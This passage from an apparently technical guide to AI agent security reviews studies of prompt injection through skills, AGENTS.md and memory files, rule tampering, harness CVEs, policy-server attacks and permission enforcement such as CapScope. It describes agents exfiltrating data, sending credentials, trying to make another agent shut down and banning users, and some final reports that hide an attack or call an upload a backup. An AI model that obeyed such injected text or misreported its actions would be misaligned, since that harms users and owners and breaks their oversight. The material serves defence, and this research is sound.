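If each of 20 paths has a 3% chance of failing, $R$ is about 46%. The formula assumes the paths are independent, and Xie and colleagues offer it only as a way of accounting for risk. Because real paths share skills and a model, they tend to fail together, so the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives.

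SCR-Bench measures the product of the two factors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them in *CompoSkill*. They placed injected instructions in long workplace tasks. They counted how often the agent passed the same sensitive material through a complete chain of skills, and how often the last step also had its harmful effect. Agents completed the chain in up to 83.3% of tasks when the instructions named the skills, and in up to 80.6% when they described only the business steps. The first count approximates $a$, and dividing the second by the first approximates $q$. Because a deliberate attacker was steering the agent, these values of $a$ are much higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work.

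### What SCR-Bench found

Each test runs in a closed environment with mock files, services and approvals. A result counts as harmful only if something in that environment changes, so merely describing a dangerous action doesn't count.

To test capability flow, Xie and colleagues ran 150 pairs of skills on nine models, five times per condition. The agent caused harm in 0% of runs with neither skill or with only the finding skill, and in 1.4% with only the acting skill. When the agent had both skills and a request that described the task without telling it to chain them, it caused harm in 33.6% of runs on average. Naming both skills and the steps in the request raised this only to 35.9%, so the models that chain the skills mostly do so without being told to.

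The near-zero baselines are not very informative, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the same target that the finding skill discovered, and an agent with only one of the two skills can hardly do that. The differences between models are more informative. With the neutral request, DeepSeek-V4's rate of harmful runs reached 91.5%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stayed below 2%, no higher than with the acting skill alone.

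To test trust transfer, Xie and colleagues gave five models 401 harmful installations each, with and without a favourable review. Without the review, four models never installed the harmful skill, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview installed it in 5.5% of trials. With the review, four of the five models installed it in more than 96.5% of trials, according to the abstract and the detailed results, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.19%. The introduction instead reports a rate above 83.89% on most models, but the detailed results show that 83.89% is the average of all five.

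For authorisation confusion, ten models decided 118 cases, five times each. They approved risky requests in 15.7% of runs when the surrounding text was unrelated, and in 27.0% when it described the task at hand. This is a rise of 11.3 percentage points, which the abstract reports in relative terms as a 71.8% increase. No other skill had contributed anything at that stage, so the rise shows that models are sensitive to context but isn't evidence of harm passing between skills. Strong advice from another skill raised the rate to 34.0%, adding about 7 points.

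A stricter subset of 52 cases weakens the result further. Risky approvals rose from 14.6% with unrelated text to 35.1% with the task description and 39.6% with strong advice. When the other skill reported only plain findings, the rate was 18.4%, about half the rate with the task description alone. Authorisation confusion has the weakest evidence of the three mechanisms.

The table shows the five models that took all three tests.

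| Model | Capability flow, neutral request | Harmful installation after a favourable review | Risky approvals: unrelated text, then strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7%, 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0%, 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5%, 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0%, 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4%, 47.3% |

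With the neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain, but it installed every harmful skill that came with a favourable review. A builder therefore can't infer how a model will handle one kind of combination from how it handles another. The rates also don't predict how often a firm will meet such chains, because Xie and colleagues built the cases to contain them.

Zhou and colleagues tested skills from public marketplaces. They chose 560 pairs of unmodified skills that together had every capability needed for one of eight harmful results, such as sending out credentials. When the request gave only the harmless task, 17.0% of these pairs caused the harm, compared with 3.1% of pairs chosen at random and 7.1% of pairs chosen because their subject resembled the harmful result. Three scanners that examine skills individually had passed about 98% of the skills in the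 560 pairs.

### Why a flagged pair is not an attack

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for risky pairs of skills across a whole marketplace. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw platform, and used text patterns to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, starting programs and sending data over the network. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together make it possible to leak data.

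A skill that already contained a forbidden combination failed on its own, which left 651 skills and 211,575 possible pairs. For each pair, Wang and colleagues took the union of the two sets of capabilities. They flagged the pair if some forbidden combination $f$ satisfied

$$f \subseteq Cap(s_i) \cup Cap(s_j)$$

This flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%, and 71.6% of those matched the combination for leaking data.

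Some labels were wrong because the text patterns match ordinary prose. For example, "no API keys needed" can mark a skill as handling credentials. In other pairs, both capabilities were real, but no plausible task would connect them. Two language models and then a person judged 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination to estimate how many flags were correct. After weighting for how common each combination was, 18.2% were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. On that estimate, at most about 6.8% of all pairs are risky. There was only one human judge, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding, so the true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval.

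Even a correct flag shows only that the parts needed for harm are present. The model still has to issue the calls, and the harness has to let them run. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would issue the calls, with permission prompts off. When given short descriptions of capabilities, three Claude models attempted the forbidden action in 17 of 81 trials, and in none of the 27 trials that used injected instructions. The researchers then used the full text of real skills, in 13 pairs that shared a popular note-taking skill, and explicitly asked the model to download and run a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download call in all 39 trials and the complete sequence in 36. In a smaller rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku issued the complete sequence every time, Opus 4.7 usually stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

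A control experiment showed that these trials are weak evidence about combinations. Wang and colleagues put the same request to six models from other companies and changed only the installed skills. The models agreed to it in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the flagged pair. The explicit request produced the behaviour, and the pair did not make it more likely. The control recorded written replies, not tool calls, and left out Haiku, so it doesn't settle the matter for that model. But the result fits how coding agents work. In the trials with Claude, the agent already had a command line, so it could download and run a file whatever skills were installed. The harness's permissions determine what an agent can do, so a union of skill capabilities shows only what the skills might lead it to do.

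Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter test in *Scan Before You Install*. Their scanner looks for a route by which one skill's output actually reaches another skill's action. They confirmed two combined vulnerabilities among 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, or about 1.26 million possible pairs. The scanner may have missed others, since nobody knows the true number.

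In the first case, one skill retrieves old conversations and another posts to Slack. The two skills share no file and never call each other, so only the agent's context connects them. An earlier session had stored a web page containing an injected instruction, which came back when the agent retrieved that session. With shell commands approved in advance, an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message in 2 of 12 runs, and one running GLM-5 followed the instruction in 7 of 12. In the second case, a skill that monitors news feeds brought in an attacker's web address, and a diagnostic skill sent a login token to that address in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

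### When one approval covers a later action

One of the parts can be a permission the user has already given. In October 2025, *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* demonstrated this with Claude Code and Anthropic's published skill for editing slides. The researchers added a line to the skill calling for a backup after each edit, and a "backup" script that uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

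They then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Editing slides involves running Python commands. When the agent asked for permission, they chose the option to allow the command and not be asked again. The backup script was also a Python command, so the harness later ran it without asking for permission. The agent's closing summary described the upload as a backup.

Unlike in the pairs above, one part here was malicious. The user's approval was reasonable for the task they had in mind, but it covered a kind of command, not just that task. The researchers gave no success rate, and the version of the product they tested is now a year old. In Claude's web interface, the network settings blocked the same skill's upload, but the researchers then had the agent present a link containing a password, which would leak if the user opened the link.

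Gandhi and colleagues conclude that approving individual skills does not authorise every transfer of data between them. A transfer that exceeds the user's instructions is unauthorised even if each tool call complies with the permission settings. A review should therefore include any standing approval in its list of parts and describe everything that approval would allow.

### A review procedure for pairs and chains

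The following procedure combines Wang and colleagues' capability check with the tests that Gandhi and colleagues apply to each suspected chain. Both teams wrote their methods for skills, but the procedure also applies to rules and standing approvals.

1. For every part in the inventory, write down what it reads or produces, and what it sends, changes, installs or approves.
2. Start from the actions that are hard to undo, and look for parts that could supply their content, choose their target or make them seem approved.
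3. Put the four questions in the table below to every link in the chain, except the last question, which concerns the chain as a whole.
4. If every answer is yes, break the chain at one point and check again for other routes to the same result.
5. Repeat the review for any part that is new or has changed, including a new standing approval.

| Question | The shop's logging and mailing rules |
|---|---|
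| Does one part produce the material in question? | Yes. Full logs include the database password. |
| Does the next part use it in an action or decision? | Yes. The agent mails the test log. |
| Can the agent carry it across without the user choosing that item? | Yes. It attaches the log after every repair. |
| Does the final result exceed what the principal authorised? | Yes. The firm agreed to share test results, not its password. |

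The shop can break this chain by removing passwords from logs or by mailing a short test report instead. For the Slack case, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner recommended replacing the sending skill with one whose send tool has its own approval setting. The user can then keep the standing approval for shell commands and still confirm each message. An instruction in the skill to ask first would protect less, because injected text may lead the agent to ignore it.

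Software can do part of this work. Wang and colleagues propose a check at installation that compares a new skill with those already present and takes under a millisecond. Its fast mode warns only if the new skill completes a forbidden combination that the installed set did not already contain. The shop's agent can already read files and send mail, so if the check counted those permissions, it would never warn about that combination, even if later skills added new ways to carry it out. A slower mode compares the new skill with each installed one and avoids much of this problem, but it examines only pairs.

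Gandhi and colleagues' scanner follows longer chains. On 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, 98.7% of its warnings were correct, and it found 99.6% of the risky sets. These are strong results, but they come from constructed cases in a single benchmark. The scanner also depended on a language model to propose links. On two of the three mechanisms, fixed code checks alone found 54.7% of the risky sets and none of the cases of authorisation confusion, where the link exists only in prose. Because the scanner keeps only one route for each type of problem between the same two skills, a builder who closes that route should run the scanner again.

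The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With $n$ parts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and $n(n-1)(n-2)$ chains of three if order matters.

| Parts | Pairs | Ordered chains of three | Ordered chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, as in the shop's inventory | 21 | 210 | 840 |
| 10 | 45 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 20 | 190 | 6,840 | 116,280 |

According to Liu and colleagues' *CompoSkill*, users typically install 10 to 20 skills. A computer can compare that many almost instantly, so most of the time goes to human review. If a scanner flagged 22% of pairs, as in Wang and colleagues' survey, someone would have to judge 42 of the 190 pairs among 20 skills. At 15 minutes each, that would take more than ten hours, and most of the flags would be false. Adding a twenty-first skill would create 20 new pairs and about another hour of review.

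It makes sense to check chains of two and three skills first. In the *CompoSkill* tests, adding a third skill between the one that reads and the one that acts could raise attack success, but success fell in chains of more than three. Longer chains are still a risk, because an attacker who finds a reliable one can use it.

Loading fewer parts saves more work than reviewing faster. If a task needs only 5 of the 20 skills and the harness leaves out the rest, reviewers have 10 pairs and 60 ordered chains of three to consider. The loaded parts can still combine in ways no reviewer foresaw, and only a run-time check on the sequence of actions can catch those combinations.

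## Protecting the rules from being changed

A run-time check compares the agent's actions with rules written earlier. An attacker who can change those rules doesn't have to defeat the check. For example, when a thief used a stolen account to change the deployment server listed in the shop's AGENTS.md, every later step worked correctly, but the repair went to the wrong machine.

### What an attacker can alter

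An attacker can alter text that the model reads, such as a rule file or the agent's memory, but this works only when the model follows the altered text. The attacker can also alter settings that the harness enforces, such as its list of approved commands, and these changes take effect every time. An attacker who takes over the service that supplies policy to many agents can give false rules to all of them, and an inspection of the agents themselves would find nothing wrong.

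All three last longer than an injected message. An instruction in an email usually affects only the session in which the agent reads that email, but the harness loads a rule file again in every session, for every developer who shares the project. If the model follows an altered line with probability $p$ in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ sessions is

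$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, this reaches 64% after 20 sessions. An altered setting stays in force until someone changes it back. If the altered service also handles cancellations, the attacker can stop the owner from removing the bad rule.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists changes to memory and configuration files as ways for a malicious skill to persist beyond the session. These changes remain even if the user uninstalls the skill.

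### A constitution that a stranger could edit

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with a group of agents and were encouraged to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which keeps their instructions and memory in text files and adds the instruction files to the context on every turn. The agents could edit all of these files, including their own operating instructions.

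In Case 10, a researcher named Negev asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to co-write a constitution, a set of rules for how Ash should manage the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was a GitHub Gist, a web page of text that Negev could still edit, so he could change Ash's rules without touching any file on Ash's machine.

Negev introduced his changes as holidays, each with its own prescribed behaviour. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Another called for styles of speech such as pirate jargon. A third let Ash send professional emails on request without asking permission. Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than direct rules would have.

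Negev then asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution. Ash complied and emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Negev also added a table of banned members with alleged reasons, such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed those people from the server, including some of the researchers. Other agents asked Ash about the constitution, and it gave them the link and explained the rules, although nobody had told it to.

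Ash's first mistake was to let someone with no authority over it write its standing rules. It then accepted an editable document instead of a fixed version. Comparing Ash's memory file with an earlier copy would not have exposed the later edits, because the link in the file stayed the same. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failure to Ash's inability to reason about why it had these rules or to notice that someone was updating them. An ordinary program could have detected the updates by comparing the linked page with a saved copy.

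In Case 12, another researcher tried to assert authority directly. He asked an agent to publish a fake system broadcast with encoded instructions for other agents. He then put similar instructions in an image and sent text that imitated configuration commands and administrator tags. The agent refused every request, including more than 14 variations with false tags, and replied that such tags do not grant authority.

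The two cases suggest that an agent may reject a stranger's claim of authority but accept the same stranger as a co-author. But the requests also differed. The agent could have refused because of the content alone, since the fake configuration commands came with a request for instructions on starting a car without its key, and the false tags came with a request for restricted technical content. The model may also matter, since Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 while some other agents in the study ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

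A single success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt, so counting their cases would not give a meaningful rate. They also warn against treating a refusal as proof of safety, because several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way. The successful attack in Case 10 is enough reason to keep standing rules out of documents that outsiders can edit. Agents also still need checks on forged authority, since the refusal in Case 12 is too little evidence to go without them.

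### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

The constitution could do harm only after Ash accepted it. On 25 February, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) disclosed flaws in Claude Code that did not depend on the model's judgement. Attackers could exploit them through three kinds of project settings: hooks, tool servers, and environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it runs. Teams use such settings to give every developer the same setup, but anyone who copies a stranger's repository also copies its settings.

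CVE-2025-59536 let these settings run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project, and CVE-2026-21852 let them redirect the agent's traffic to an attacker's server. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, Claude Code might send the user's key to that server as soon as the user opened the project. Check Point warns that in a shared workspace, one stolen key could let an attacker read, change or delete colleagues' files as well.

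The Machine Herald (2026) gives the dates from Check Point's timeline:

| Flaw | Reported | Patched | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 36 |
| A way around the user's consent | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 |
| Theft of the key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 61 |

Sources disagree about which of the earlier reports CVE-2025-59536 covers. ThaiCERT, for example, ties it to tool-server settings and lists the consent bypass separately.

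Check Point reported the consent bypass eight days after the first patch. A harness reads project settings in several places, and fixing one does not fix the others. A builder should therefore list every setting that can run a program, grant a permission or redirect traffic, and test each one in a folder the user has not yet trusted.

### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* described an attack that used only text. The article is based on a report by Forever Security, which says it found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

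The firm could not determine how the file arrived. It assumes that a browser saved it from a compromised website, since websites can place some kinds of file in Downloads without a click. It then reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, which is good evidence that an agent may act on such a file. However, the only evidence of a real attack is one vendor's account of one machine. Agents in controlled experiments also refused some instructions of this kind, so TechRadar's claim that agents act on anything in AGENTS.md is too strong.

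Nobody with authority had approved the file, so this was prompt injection, not rule tampering in the strict sense. It works similarly, though, because the harness identifies project rules by file name and location. Forever Security argues that the agents are working as designed and the vendors have nothing to patch. That may be true of the model, but a harness could require the user's approval before loading a rule file it hasn't loaded before, or ignore rule files in folders where browsers save downloads.

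Forever Security advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they did not write. It also recommends checking project settings for an unfamiliar server address, the kind of setting involved in CVE-2026-21852. Even if the harness waits for consent, a user who trusts a folder without reading its settings accepts that address. Anyone who finds an unfamiliar address should assume the session token has leaked and replace it.

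### Two experiments with malicious rule files

Two controlled experiments measured what happens when an attacker writes part of a rule file, and they reached very different results. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether agents write insecure code when a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file describes defensive checks as bad engineering. For each of 12 types of weakness, they prepared two such files, one that recommended leaving the checks out and one that insisted on it. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two other models, completed missing parts of C and C++ programs with and without the files. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to expose the weakness no longer triggered an error.

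The six changes in the share of secure completions ranged from -8 to +6 percentage points, and four were increases. In 30 of the 204 pairs of completions, only one completion was secure, and it was the one written with the file in half of those pairs. With one run per task, changes this small could easily be chance.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* tested a more specific instruction, to replace a common Python package with one the attacker controls. Across five packages and five models, agents imported the wrong package in 79% of tasks on average. In 68%, the finished program also ran and triggered the harmless message that stood in for an attack. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the widely used products tested, but still imported the wrong package in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the package. All the agents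 ran with confirmation prompts turned off.

| | Insecure code | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Leave out defensive checks | Import one named package |
| How the researchers wrote it | A model drafted it and people revised it | A program improved it over 20 rounds |
| Tasks | 36, all in existing repositories | Mostly new, self-contained programs |
| Outcome without the file | Sometimes insecure anyway | No reason to import the package |
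| Result | -8 to +6 points | 79% imported it |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. An agent has no reason to import an invented package unless the file mentions it, so the attack causes almost every such import. Agents write insecure code even without an attack, so a modest effect can be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues estimate that a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks can't be distinguished from chance, so they could detect only effects of about 17 percentage points or more.

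The instructions also differ in how easily an agent can follow them. An agent can import a named package by changing a line or two. The advice to leave out checks is general, and an agent might follow it in most places but keep the one check that the security test covers.

The attack's success also depends on its wording. The program that wrote the package instructions tried many versions on a stand-in agent, analysed the failures and kept the best version. In the same tests, standard hand-written tricks led to the wrong import in only 15% of tasks. The attacker did not need access to the victim's agent, because the optimised text usually worked on other models and products.

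The attack seems weaker when the agent works in an existing repository. On 43 tasks that involved changing existing projects, the rate of wrong imports fell from 79% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that the agent gives the malicious text less weight when it has more surrounding code to read. All of the insecure-code tasks took place in repositories, and an effect of 18.6 points would change fewer than seven of those 36 tasks, which is barely enough to detect.

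Newer models are a less convincing explanation, because both experiments used OpenCode with closely related versions of DeepSeek's Flash model. One found wrong imports in 75% to 94% of tasks, while the other found no consistent change in security. Neither varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The wrong imports show that a determined attacker can find text that produces a specific change, but the security experiment doesn't settle whether vaguer advice does harm.

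In one insecure-code task, Claude Code reported that it had left out extra checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to. The resulting code was insecure, although the version written without the file was not. In the package experiment, the attack succeeded in 27 of the 87 tasks examined that involved NumPy, and in three of those the agent recognised the attack but complied anyway. In another 33 tasks, the agent first used the malicious package, found that it wasn't installed and went back to the real one. If the malicious package had already been on the machine, the attack might have succeeded in as many as 60 of the 87 tasks.

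An agent's own report is a poor safeguard. In the insecure-code experiment, Claude Code mentioned the rule file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode almost never did. In 18 sessions the agents called the file an attack in their reasoning, but they named it in the final message in only four. Three of the 18 sessions produced less secure code than the same tasks without the file, and two produced more secure code.

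### Attacks on the service that supplies policy

A firm can move its rules from project files to a central service, but an attacker who takes over that service can then affect every agent. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studied this risk in SAGA, a published system for controlling which agents may contact each other. A "Byzantine" component may break the protocol in any way, including by giving false answers.

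In SAGA, a central Provider stores each owner's contact policy. When one agent wants to contact another, the Provider checks the policy and hands out a one-time key that the agents need to start talking. One part of the Provider handles requests, another decides on access, and a database keeps the records. The researchers carried out 16 attacks from these three parts, in six categories:

- keeping legitimate users or agents out of the system
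- registering users without verifying who they are, so nobody can trace their agents to a person
- leaking private data
- discarding or changing an owner's updates
- allowing contact that the policy forbids
- blocking contact that the policy permits

Discarded updates are the most deceptive of these. When an owner revokes an agent that has gone wrong, a compromised Provider can discard the request but send back a confirmation, so the owner believes that the agent has lost its access. Similarly, if IT staff at the shop tightened a rule, the policy server could confirm the change but keep sending out the old version. Checking the rule on the same server might not help, because it could show the new version to staff and the old one to agents.

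Laws and colleagues compare several defences. The strongest keeps copies of the Provider on several machines and requires enough of them to agree on every operation. It needs four machines to tolerate one compromised copy. For the most common requests, its throughput was only about 1% of ordinary SAGA's. The delay for a single contact is easier to accept. It was about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3, in a test where the models' processing took 8 to 34 seconds.

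A defence with lower overhead uses a separate monitor to compare the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database. Each request should match exactly one correct change. In the test, the system kept about 95% of its normal capacity and the monitor caught every attack after a short delay, but the monitor needs logs that the attacker can't falsify.

Users can also audit the Provider with requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, they can register a test agent, revoke it and then try to reach it. If a user makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds, the Provider misbehaves on each with probability $\alpha$, and a check detects misbehaviour with probability $q$, the expected time to detection is

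$$\frac{\delta}{1 - (1 - \alpha q)^m}$$

An auditor running four perfect checks every 15 seconds would detect a Provider that cheats 30% of the time in about 20 seconds, and one that cheats 1% of the time in a little over six minutes. Auditing kept about 85% of capacity in the tests, but the attacks in those tests targeted all users and agents indiscriminately. An attacker interested in a single agent could treat every new test agent honestly, and the audit would find nothing.

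None of these defences stops a compromised Provider from leaking the data it holds. They also don't help if someone steals an owner's login and submits a harmful change in the normal way, because every honest copy will accept it.

### Safeguards and what each misses

Giving a rule an owner limits who can change it. The shop could require the release manager's approval for any change to AGENTS.md, the skills folder or the harness settings, and deny the agent write access to all three. This would stop an injected instruction from adding a line to the rule file. It would not help if someone stole the release manager's account, and it would not protect a page that the rule file links to. The shop must also block the agent from renaming or moving these items. Joshi warns that a sandbox rule protects a path and not the file itself, so an agent that can rename a folder could put a different file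 at the same path.

Memory is harder to protect this way because the agent has to write to it. A builder can instead limit how memory is used. If the harness treats memory as notes and loads standing rules only from files the agent cannot write to, a link like Ash's has less authority.

Pinned versions prevent silent changes. When a principal approves a rule file $r$, the harness stores its hash $H(r)$, a short code that a program computes from the contents and that in practice changes whenever they do. Later, it loads the file $r'$ only if

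$$H(r') = H(r)$$

The edit made to the shop's AGENTS.md from the stolen account would fail this test. Ash's constitution would have passed if the hash had covered only the memory file, so the harness must also pin every linked document and script. Pinning doesn't protect against a version that was already malicious when it was approved, and it can keep a faulty rule in use after its author has corrected it.

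A signature shows that whoever holds a secret key approved the exact text. The harness, not the model, should verify it, because a sentence claiming that a file is signed doesn't prove that it is. Signatures would prevent a compromised policy server from inventing new rules, but the server could still send an old policy with a valid signature. The signed text therefore needs a version number and an expiry date, and agents should reject any policy older than the last one they received. Signatures also don't protect against a dishonest signer or a stolen key.

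Review can catch a bad rule before anyone pins or signs it, but a hurried reviewer could easily approve files like those in the insecure-code experiment, which avoided words such as "security" and read like ordinary engineering advice. Automated detectors don't solve this problem. The package researchers tested five of them on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 containing their attack text. One detector missed every attack, and two others missed about half. One that uses GPT-5 to judge files missed 20% but also flagged 34% of the ordinary files, probably because rule files normally contain instructions. The most balanced detector missed 21% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary files. Among 1,000 files with one malicious file, it would raise about 110 false alarms and have about a one-in-five chance of missing the attack. A detector can help reviewers decide what to read first,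 but they still have to read changes to the rules as carefully as changes to code.

Under Joshi's harness card P6, which covers settings, nothing declared in a folder's files may run or grant permissions until the user trusts the folder. The strict version also ties project hooks and tool servers to a hash or to the exact command the user approved, so a later change needs new approval. The card lists mistakes such as comparing folder names carelessly, which may accept "home-evil" as part of "home", and letting a tool server keep its approval after its command changes.

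Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, passed his check for P6, but its hash covers only the settings that name a hook, not the script the hook runs, so someone can rewrite the script after the user has approved it. P6 also does little against the file in the Downloads folder, because that file declared no permissions and contained only text for the model to read. To stop such files, a builder must also keep rule text out of the context until the user has trusted the folder.

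Card P8 protects standing approvals. The harness must save them in a file that the model can't write to in any mode, and must show the user what an approval covers before saving it. An approval to leave the sandbox applies only to a byte-for-byte identical command. To test the write protection, a builder tries to write to the approvals file with every file tool and from the command line, in every mode, and checks that all attempts fail. The command line needs particular attention because it may be able to reach a settings file in the user's home folder that the agent's file tools can't access.

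P8 also passed in Crewroom, but it protects only the record of what the user approved. If the user gave standing approval for a whole tool, an altered rule can make the agent use that tool for anything the tool can do, without changing the approvals file. Even approving only an exact command may be too broad. If the shop's developer approves a command that runs a deployment script and someone later changes the script, the harness will still run the command without asking, because the command itself hasn't changed.

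## Enforcing limits outside the model

A builder can pin a rule file, but not the test output, web pages and mail that an agent reads while it works. Some of this text will change what the model proposes. Several recent designs accept this, and try only to keep the text from changing what the agent is permitted to do. With $I$ for the input from principals and $x$ for everything else the model reads, their principle is

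$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid I, x), \qquad a_t \text{ runs only if } a_t \in P(I)$$

The outside text $x$ affects the proposed action $a_t$ but not the permitted set $P$. This holds only if a program checks every call (Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation) and $P$ exists before the agent reads anything from outside.

### How CapScope fixes permissions in advance

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) uses a harness add-on called CapScope to apply the principle to coding agents. Suppose the shop's developer again asks the agent to fix a failing test.

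Before the agent opens any file, CapScope makes a separate model call that contains only the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model predicts which files and commands the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a list of permissions, which it fixes as the upper limit for the session. At the shop, this limit would let agents read the project, change files in the source folder and run the tests, but would not include mail or deployment. CapScope would set the limit before any model had read AGENTS.md.

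Each permission pairs a kind of action $e$ (read, write or execute) with a condition $\varphi$ on the details. If $\mathit{eff}(t)$ is the kind of action that tool $t$ performs, a call to $t$ with arguments $\mathbf{a}$ runs only if the agent has a permission for which

$$\mathit{eff}(t) = e \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(\mathbf{a}) = \text{true}$$

For a file, the harness resolves any symbolic links in the path, then checks that the path lies inside a given folder. For a command, it checks that the opening words match an approved command. It splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command joined to the test command. Bouras and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, but unlike the tickets that Hardy wanted, they stay in a table that the model can't read or change.

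The work then passes to several agents. An orchestrator, which assigns tasks to the others, has a runner run the tests, a patcher edit the code and a verifier run the tests again. The orchestrator requests a set of permissions $C'$ for each sub-agent, and the harness grants only those that fit under the ceiling $D$:

$$\Sigma_{sub} = \{c' \in C' \mid c' \preceq c \text{ for some } c \in D\}$$

Here $c' \preceq c$ means $c'$ allows the same kind of action as $c$ and covers no more than $c$ does. The orchestrator can narrow write access from the source folder to a single file, but it can't widen that access. This is attenuation, the practice of passing on only a subset of one's permissions.

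From then on, the harness checks each call against the permissions of the agent that made it. In one example, a contributor alters a test so that its output includes an official-looking request to replace a signing key in the source code. The contributor knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. Under CapScope, the runner reads the request but has no write permission, so the harness refuses the change. A list of forbidden files would not catch this attack because the target is an ordinary source file, and neither would a single policy for the whole task, because the repair requires write access to that folder.

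The contributor's line about deploying every repair fails earlier, because the ceiling doesn't include deployment and no agent can receive more than the ceiling allows. If a task does include deployment, the permission should name the server. CapScope matches commands by their opening words, so a permission that names only the deploy command would also allow a command in AGENTS.md that deploys to the attacker's server.

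CapScope doesn't meet the strict requirement in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that no part of a policy come from a model. Its safeguard is that the model drafts the policy before it can read a hostile file. File names remain a gap because an outsider can put instructions in them, and the tests did not cover this. The shop could close this gap by having the developer choose a prepared profile as the upper limit on permissions.

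### What CapScope prevented and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues compared four kinds of limit across five small Python repairs, using the same team of agents and the same model, qwen3.5-flash. They placed an injected instruction in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output, and ran each combination three times, for 300 runs. The instruction asked for something plausible that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities.

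| Limit | Attacks that took effect, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The outside text still led the model to propose the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary operations that weren't on it.

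All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which was also the most effective route against the shared policy (11 of 15 runs). The orchestrator reads that file and requests the sub-agents' permissions, so a line in the file can lead it to request any permissions the attack needs, within the ceiling. An attack can also succeed when a permission is broader than the subtask requires.

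A permitted action may still serve the wrong purpose. If the patcher reads a hostile comment, it can write a backdoor into a file that it is allowed to change. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining CapScope with a sandbox and controls on where data flows. Narrower permissions still help, since CapScope allowed 3 attacks where the shared policy allowed 33, with the same number of repairs. But every attack in the test involved an action the repair didn't need, so the results are weak evidence of how well CapScope stops an attacker who only wants the repair done badly.

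Permitted commands can cause the same problem as a skill's script. Running the tests also runs the project's code, and the harness doesn't monitor what that code does, so a hostile test could use a deployment key stored on the developer's machine.

CapScope more than doubled the mean time. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean above the median of 208 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the attack, it tried again after a refusal. Those retries account for some of the delay, though the test can't separate their effect from the time spent setting up sub-agents.

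Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the first step left out the write permission the repair needed. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. In the other three, the repair was finished but time ran out.

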